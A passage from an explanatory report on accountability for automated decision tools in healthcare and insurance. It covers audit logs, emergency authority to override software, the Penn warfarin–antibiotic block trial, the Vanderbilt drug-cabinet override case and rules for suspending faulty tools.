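A record of a WISeR decision should also state how the reviewer's employer is paid, because that company receives a share of the spending it prevents. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained a Medicare guide under which low quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5–10%.

### Hospital certification and named reviewers

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on AI in 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by the lawyers Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes the guidance as non-binding and lists its themes, including governance, transparency and the reporting of safety events. In 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying hospitals for responsible use of AI, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases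 AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the certification assesses an organisation's governance, not individual AI products or uses. A hospital with good policies might therefore be certified even if staff on one of its wards treated every alert as an order.

The American Medical Association wants insurers to identify the people who review their decisions. Henry reports in *AMA adds more to its game plan to fix prior authorization* that the association's delegates voted in 2026 to seek laws requiring reviewers to give their full name, specialty and national identification number. Reviewers would also need a licence in the appropriate state, so that its medical board could discipline them. The association also wants insurers to disclose when they use AI, and wants technical standards to make clear whether a human reviewed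 a decision.

These measures would help a treating physician who can't find out who refused a request. They would do less about hidden overrides, where the record already names someone. The association's policy also holds insurers' medical directors liable for prior authorization decisions. If insurers had to provide only a name, the reviewer could be blamed for a target that someone else had set. Requiring insurers to record the target and the time available alongside the name would reduce that risk.

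### Decision2Care's record of each step

Some developers are building detailed records into the software. A language model that investigates a patient's illness leaves a transcript, but the model's explanation may omit the finding that led to its conclusion. Decision2Care, the system described in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, makes its decisions without written reasoning. At each step, a model receives a question with a fixed set of answers, such as which disease the patient has or whether to order a scan, and returns a probability for each answer. A separate program applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test when its probability reaches 0.5. The log stores the question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule.

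In one case, a patient had abdominal pain soon after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, though the patient no longer had one, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lung. The probability of a clot, which was the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. Someone reading the log can find both the early mistake and the result that corrected it.

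The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions to a Boston hospital, covering 12 diseases. It was right in 86.5% of cases, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for agents based on language models. It took about 2 seconds per case, while the agents took more than 90. This speed let the researchers remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changed. When they removed two blood tests for pancreatitis, accuracy for patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points. In four cases the system gave a wrong diagnosis with high confidence, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report.

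This is close to an ideal record of what software did, but it is long. The system answers an average of 233 questions per case, so a clinician who spent three seconds on each would need about 12 minutes. An investigator could reasonably spend that long after a patient was harmed, but the rehabilitation physician had eight minutes in total.

The log also covers only the software. An investigator can rerun the program without the therapist's note, but cannot rerun the physician's decision. A hospital with this log and a bare attestation could explain exactly how the software reached its recommendation and still not know whether anyone had considered that recommendation.

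### No evidence yet on what happens after an error

El Arab and colleagues found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability, and none that evaluated redress after an AI-related error. Four of the 28 reports they reviewed concerned systems in use with patients, and in all four a nurse or physician kept the final say over clinical decisions. In several others, nurses only rated the outputs afterwards, so those studies could not test whether a nurse could have stopped a mistake.

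The review covers only English-language journal articles on nursing and related work, so relevant studies may exist elsewhere. But because of this gap, the case for fuller records still rests mostly on reasoning. Researchers could test it by giving investigators a set of past errors, half with only an attestation and half with a full record. They could then compare how often the investigators correctly identified what determined the outcome, and whether patients got an explanation they could use in an appeal.

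## Emergency authority to act at once against or without the system

Emergency authority lets a named person act at once against or without the automated component and justify the action afterwards. A full record helps an investigator months after an error, but Adam Hart, the nurse who refused to give the fluids that a sepsis protocol required, had only minutes to act. If his hospital had set up emergency authority properly, he would have known in advance whether he could withhold the fluids, for how long, and whom to call.

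The hospital would have had to decide what triggers the authority, who holds it, what it permits and how long it lasts. It would also have had to decide what the person who uses it must record afterwards, who reviews the decision and how the person who made it is protected from reprisal. If the authority has no time limit, an exception can become the normal way of working. If staff expect punishment, they will follow the alert even when the policy allows them to override it.

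### Three conditions for acting first

Luo, Cho and Cho (2026), in *When advance directives clash with family consent*, set out most of these parts for end-of-life care in China and South Korea. Their framework has nothing to do with AI. It concerns patients who may have signed an advance directive refusing some treatment, and whose families may want something else. A valid directive normally settles the matter, but a patient who is struggling to breathe could die before anyone finds it. Doctors may therefore stabilise the patient first if all of these conditions hold:

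- The patient is unstable and in immediate danger of death.
- Nobody has a directive at hand that they can verify at once and that applies to the situation.
- The treatment is necessary and reasonably reversible, so that it buys time to check.

In one example, an 80-year-old man with chronic lung disease arrives at an emergency department, and his family refuses a breathing tube on his behalf. After 25 minutes, staff find a signed directive in his cardiology records against mechanical ventilation under any circumstances, and they verify it five minutes later. During those first 30 minutes, the three conditions would have allowed doctors to insert a tube if he would otherwise have died. After that, doctors must follow the directive, and a doctor issues a do-not-intubate order 45 minutes after his arrival.

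The reversibility condition is the most useful for automated components. If Hart held the fluids for ten minutes while a physician examined the patient, someone could still start them afterwards. A large volume of fluid is much harder to remove from a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it. But delay also harms patients with sepsis, so the authority to hold the fluids should expire quickly. The table compares the framework with a possible version for Hart's ward.

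| Part | Luo and colleagues | A possible version for a sepsis protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The three conditions | A specific reason why fluid could harm this patient |
| Holder | The treating team, with a responsible clinician signing | The nurse at the bedside |
| What it permits | Stabilising treatment | Holding the fluid while the rest of the protocol continues |
| When it ends | The patient is stable, or staff have verified a directive | A physician examines the patient, within ten minutes |
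| Written record | Trigger, time window, actions and how care returned to the normal rules | What the nurse saw, when, and whom the nurse called |
| Review | Ethics consultation if the dispute continues | A nurse and a physician from another ward, within a week |
| Protection | A presumption in favour of clinicians who followed the steps | No discipline for a refusal in good faith, even if the alert was right |

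The presumption in the last row is rebuttable, so a patient's family could still try to prove that the clinician acted wrongly. The presumption gives clinicians a good reason to follow the procedure, but it would give less protection to a nurse who made the right decision and documented it badly.

Nobody has yet tried the framework on a ward. Two of its designers worked through 12 written cases separately and agreed on 10. One disagreement was over whether a refusal of "mechanical ventilation" covered a short period after an operation. They added a checklist and then agreed on all 12. This is a reasonable test of whether the rules are consistent, but it doesn't show whether an emergency physician could apply them under pressure.

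### An exception for emergency scans

Some software has a built-in exception for emergencies. Saleem and colleagues mention an "emergency medical exception" that let physicians bypass an automated system's recommendations entirely. In their text, they attribute it to Fishe's *Implementation and Equity Are the Keys for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), but that is a two-page editorial. In one of their tables, they instead attribute it to the study of scan requests by Mattay and colleagues, which is more plausible because the software in that study served a federal programme with an exception of this kind.

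A CMS programme aimed to make physicians consult software about whether an advanced scan was appropriate before ordering it. Its rules covered emergency departments, according to FindLaw, but the law behind them exempted patients with an emergency medical condition. CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* states that the agency paused the programme and rescinded its rules in January 2024. A hospital that still uses the software must therefore decide whether to keep exempting these patients.

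Physicians in Mattay and colleagues' study may seldom have needed emergency authority, because they could dismiss an alert in seconds. They most often did so because they disagreed with the software's score (32%) or because a consultant had asked for the scan (25%), according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support has little impact on image-ordering behaviors, single-center study finds*. Emergency authority matters much more when the software blocks the order.

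### A block that worked and delayed treatment

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block of this kind in a randomised trial published in 2010. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already telephoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians went ahead anyway.

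*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial's design. Starting in August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, most of them trainee physicians, to two groups. For one group, the software refused to process the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. For the other, the pharmacists continued their calls.

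Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the block a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could get past it only by a deliberately inconvenient method. They could telephone the pharmacy or state in the alert window that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians gave that reason for only seven alerts.

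| | Block | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who triggered an alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Alerts after which the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 57.2% | 13.5% |

In the comparison group, an alert means an occasion when the software would have shown one. Of the 194 blocked orders, 111 ended without a reorder. At the comparison group's rate, 26 would have, so the block seems to have stopped about 85. Its effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

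Every month the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed because of the block, and they found four. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The university's ethics board nevertheless ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because the block seemed so certain to work that it might be wrong to withhold it from half the clinicians.

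The trial's main measure counted every abandoned order as a success, whether the clinician had given up on a dangerous combination or on a drug the patient urgently needed. The researchers also did not measure how many bleeds the block prevented, and Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. If all four delayed patients were among the 52 whose orders triggered the block, the rate of delay was about 8%, but with so few patients the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

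The wording of the message may have contributed to the four delays, two of which involved warfarin. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic saw an instruction to contact the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic first. A patient with both a clot and a serious infection might need the two drugs together. A clinician could have telephoned the pharmacist about either drug, but a trainee ordering warfarin on a night shift could reasonably have concluded that there was no exception.

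Afterwards the hospitals went back to relying on the pharmacist's call. Penn Medicine reported at the time that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

### Drug cabinets and the conviction of RaDonda Vaught

A bypass that is too easy to use can also be dangerous. Hospital wards keep many drugs in locked electronic cabinets. A nurse normally selects a patient and sees only the drugs on that patient's list, which a pharmacist has usually checked. The override function gives access to many more drugs, so that the nurse can get one in an emergency before the pharmacist has processed the order.

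On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, needed the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient having a scan. Vaught typed "VE" into the drug cabinet and did not find it, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override, typed "VE" again and took out the first drug that appeared. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. Murphey died the next day.

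UF Health's *The Vanderbilt Case* (2022) lists the checks that Vaught then missed. She did not confirm the name of the drug or notice the warning on the vial's lid that it contained a paralysing agent. She had to mix the vecuronium from a powder, although Versed comes only as a liquid. She also left without monitoring the patient. The override had already removed one automated check, and the hospital's radiology department lacked a second because it had no scanner to match the drug to the patient's wristband.

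In March 2022, a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. She received three years' probation and no jail time, according to *Is a Healthcare Infection a Medical Error?*, an article about the case's effect on patient safety. The state nursing board had revoked her licence the year before.

KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that prosecutors presented the override itself as reckless. Vaught had told the nursing board that nurses used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids, and that the hospital had instructed them to because a new records system was causing delays. Her lawyer blamed software problems that hindered communication between the cabinets, the records system and the pharmacy, according to Fortune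 (2022).

The hospital's medication safety officer testified that the technical problems had ended weeks before Murphey's death. A former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, said that all the hospital's nurses faced delays in late 2017 and could use overrides to get round them. Nurses may have kept using overrides out of habit after the hospital fixed the fault. But a fault would not explain this override, since Versed was on Murphey's list under its other name.

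The hospital's conduct after the death is harder to defend. It fired Vaught, did not report the error to regulators although the law required it to, and settled with Murphey's family on terms that barred them from discussing the death publicly. It told the medical examiner's office that Murphey had died of natural causes. Regulators learned of the error from an anonymous tip in October 2018. According to a timeline from UTCLE, a legal education programme at the University of Texas, the state health department decided later that month not to discipline Vaught. It eventually reversed that decision.

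At the trial, a state investigator testified that the health department had believed the hospital carried a "heavy burden of responsibility". The department did not penalise the hospital, although federal inspectors required it to submit a plan of correction. It is fair to ask why Vaught did not read the vial, since she had time to do so. If her account of the instructions is accurate, the hospital's managers should also have had to explain why they had nurses use an emergency function for everyday work.

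A patient waiting for a scan is not in immediate danger, so an authority limited to emergencies would not have covered this override. But a hospital cannot enforce that limit while nurses need the override to get basic supplies. Routine use also makes review nearly useless. Suppose nurses override a hospital's cabinets 1,000 times a month, and 10 of those are emergencies. A reviewer who checks 20 overrides at random has about an 18% chance of seeing an emergency. If nurses used the override only in emergencies, the reviewer could read all 10 cases.

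The hospital can also replace some of the protection that a bypass removes. Omnicell, which makes these cabinets, introduced a five-letter search for overrides in 2020, but hospitals have to opt in, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Its competitor BD made five letters standard in 2022. A nurse who has to type "verse" will not see vecuronium in the results. A hospital could also ask a second nurse to read the label of any paralysing drug when the situation allows.

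How a hospital responds to a mistake affects whether staff will use the authority again. UF Health describes how a three-year-old boy, Sebastian Ferrero, died at its hospital after a nurse gave him about ten times the intended dose of a drug during a test. The hospital told his parents, reported the death to the state, settled within months and changed its safeguards. None of the staff lost their licences or faced criminal charges. This is UF Health's own account, but staff who have seen a colleague treated this way have less reason to hide an error or avoid an override in an emergency.

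### Urgent care and insurers' deadlines

Insurance law gives clinicians the most freedom in the emergency department. A 1986 federal law requires hospitals to examine and stabilize patients with emergencies, and a hospital may not seek an insurer's authorization before it has begun to do so. Medicare Advantage plans and most private plans must cover emergency care without prior authorization. They must judge whether a patient had an emergency by what a prudent person with average medical knowledge would have thought. A plan must therefore cover a man who arrives with crushing chest pain even if the cause turns out to be indigestion. A hospital could judge a nurse's emergency decision the same way, by what was reasonable at the time.

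Medicare Advantage also has a rule, 42 CFR 422.113, for the period just after an emergency. Once the patient is stable, the hospital asks the insurer to approve further care. If the insurer does not respond within an hour, it must pay for care that maintains or improves the patient's condition. If the two sides disagree and the insurer has no physician available to discuss the case, the treating physician may continue treatment until one is available. This works as an emergency authority because the trigger is clear and the physician does not have to wait for an unresponsive insurer.

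Other urgent care has to wait for a decision. A physician can require a Medicare Advantage insurer to hurry by stating that the normal wait could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover, and the insurer then has up to 72 hours. Employer plans have the same limit for urgent claims. The physician's statement speeds up the answer but does not change it. If a Medicare Advantage insurer refuses, an urgent appeal to the insurer can take another 72 hours, and an outside review 72 more:

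3 × 72 hours = 9 days

A patient may need to start chemotherapy this week yet not be ill enough for the emergency department to treat the cancer.

The rehabilitation patient can go directly to an independent reviewer, which is faster, but only if she asks in time. The stairs at home do not make her case an emergency, and nobody treating her can extend her coverage for two days while someone reads the therapist's note. An exception for a fixed category of patients, such as the one for end-of-life care in Australia's home-care programme, might not help her either.

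Medicaid has a narrow emergency authority that other insurers could copy. When a state requires prior authorization for an outpatient drug, federal law makes it respond within 24 hours and allow at least a 72-hour supply in an emergency. Under a similar rule, a treating physician could certify that ending the rehabilitation patient's coverage on day 17 would be dangerous, and the insurer would pay for three more days while a reviewer examined the case. At $500 a day, a mistaken certificate would cost the insurer $1,500, a loss it could recover from more easily than a 78-year-old woman could recover from a fall on the stairs.

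Nursing facilities are paid for each extra day, so some physicians might certify every patient, and the certificate would become as routine as the override at Vanderbilt. The insurer could review certificates afterwards and recover the cost of unjustified ones from the facility. It should not be able to charge the patient, who would otherwise have to weigh the danger of going home against the risk of a bill.

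### Protection for nurses who refuse

Texas's Nursing Practice Act gives nurses unusually clear protection. It allows a nurse to refuse to do anything that would violate nursing law or the state board's rules, as long as the nurse gives that reason at the time, and it forbids retaliation. The law does not mention algorithms, but it doesn't need to, because an unsafe order is just as dangerous from an automated protocol as from a physician.

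A Texas nurse who is unsure about an instruction can ask a committee of other nurses to review it. The employer may not punish the nurse for asking in good faith, and the state board may not discipline the nurse for following the instruction while the review is pending. The review suits a dispute about a standing protocol better than one about a patient who needs treatment within minutes. These protections would not have helped Vaught, because they do not bind prosecutors and she had not objected to anything.

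Union contracts usually allow an employer to discipline staff only for just cause, so a nurse can ask an arbitrator to decide whether a refusal was reasonable. But arbitrators generally expect employees to obey an instruction first and file a grievance later, unless obeying would be dangerous. That exception developed mainly to protect workers themselves. A contract that deals with clinical software should therefore state that the exception also covers danger to patients and applies even if the software later proves right. Otherwise, a nurse in Hart's position could lose the case just because the patient did have sepsis.

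### Who may switch off a faulty tool

A nurse who goes against a faulty tool's alert protects one patient, but the tool will go on affecting others until someone stops it. In Strom and colleagues' trial, the researchers had to monitor for harm every month, and the ethics board could end the experiment without their agreement. A hospital that installs purchased software outside a trial has no such board unless it creates one.

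Saleem and colleagues recommend that hospitals name an owner for each system and keep documented rights to override it. The owner may have championed the tool and may be asleep when it fails, so it would be safer to let the senior nurse or physician on duty suspend it on the ward for the rest of the shift. The owner and a clinician from outside the project could then decide together whether to turn it back on.

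Suspending a tool can also harm patients. If a hospital switched off the software that sorts a radiologist's queue by urgency, urgent patients would go back to waiting their turn. The hospital needs a fallback, such as a nurse who picks out the most urgent requests by hand, and staff need to practise it before the tool fails.

Once its postponed rules take effect, the EU's AI Act will require developers to give high-risk systems a stop button or a similar way to halt them safely. An organisation that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator. The organisation must still decide which staff may press the button.

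Emergency authority doesn't help if nobody notices the fault, as happened with the scores in Allegheny County. A sudden rise in overrides on a ward should therefore prompt a check of the tool as well as the staff.

Switching off a model also leaves its earlier outputs in place. If the insurer withdrew its length-of-stay model on day 10, the rehabilitation patient's file would still give day 17 as the target, and the software would still prompt the coordinator on day 14. Whoever suspends the model needs authority to clear the dates it already set.
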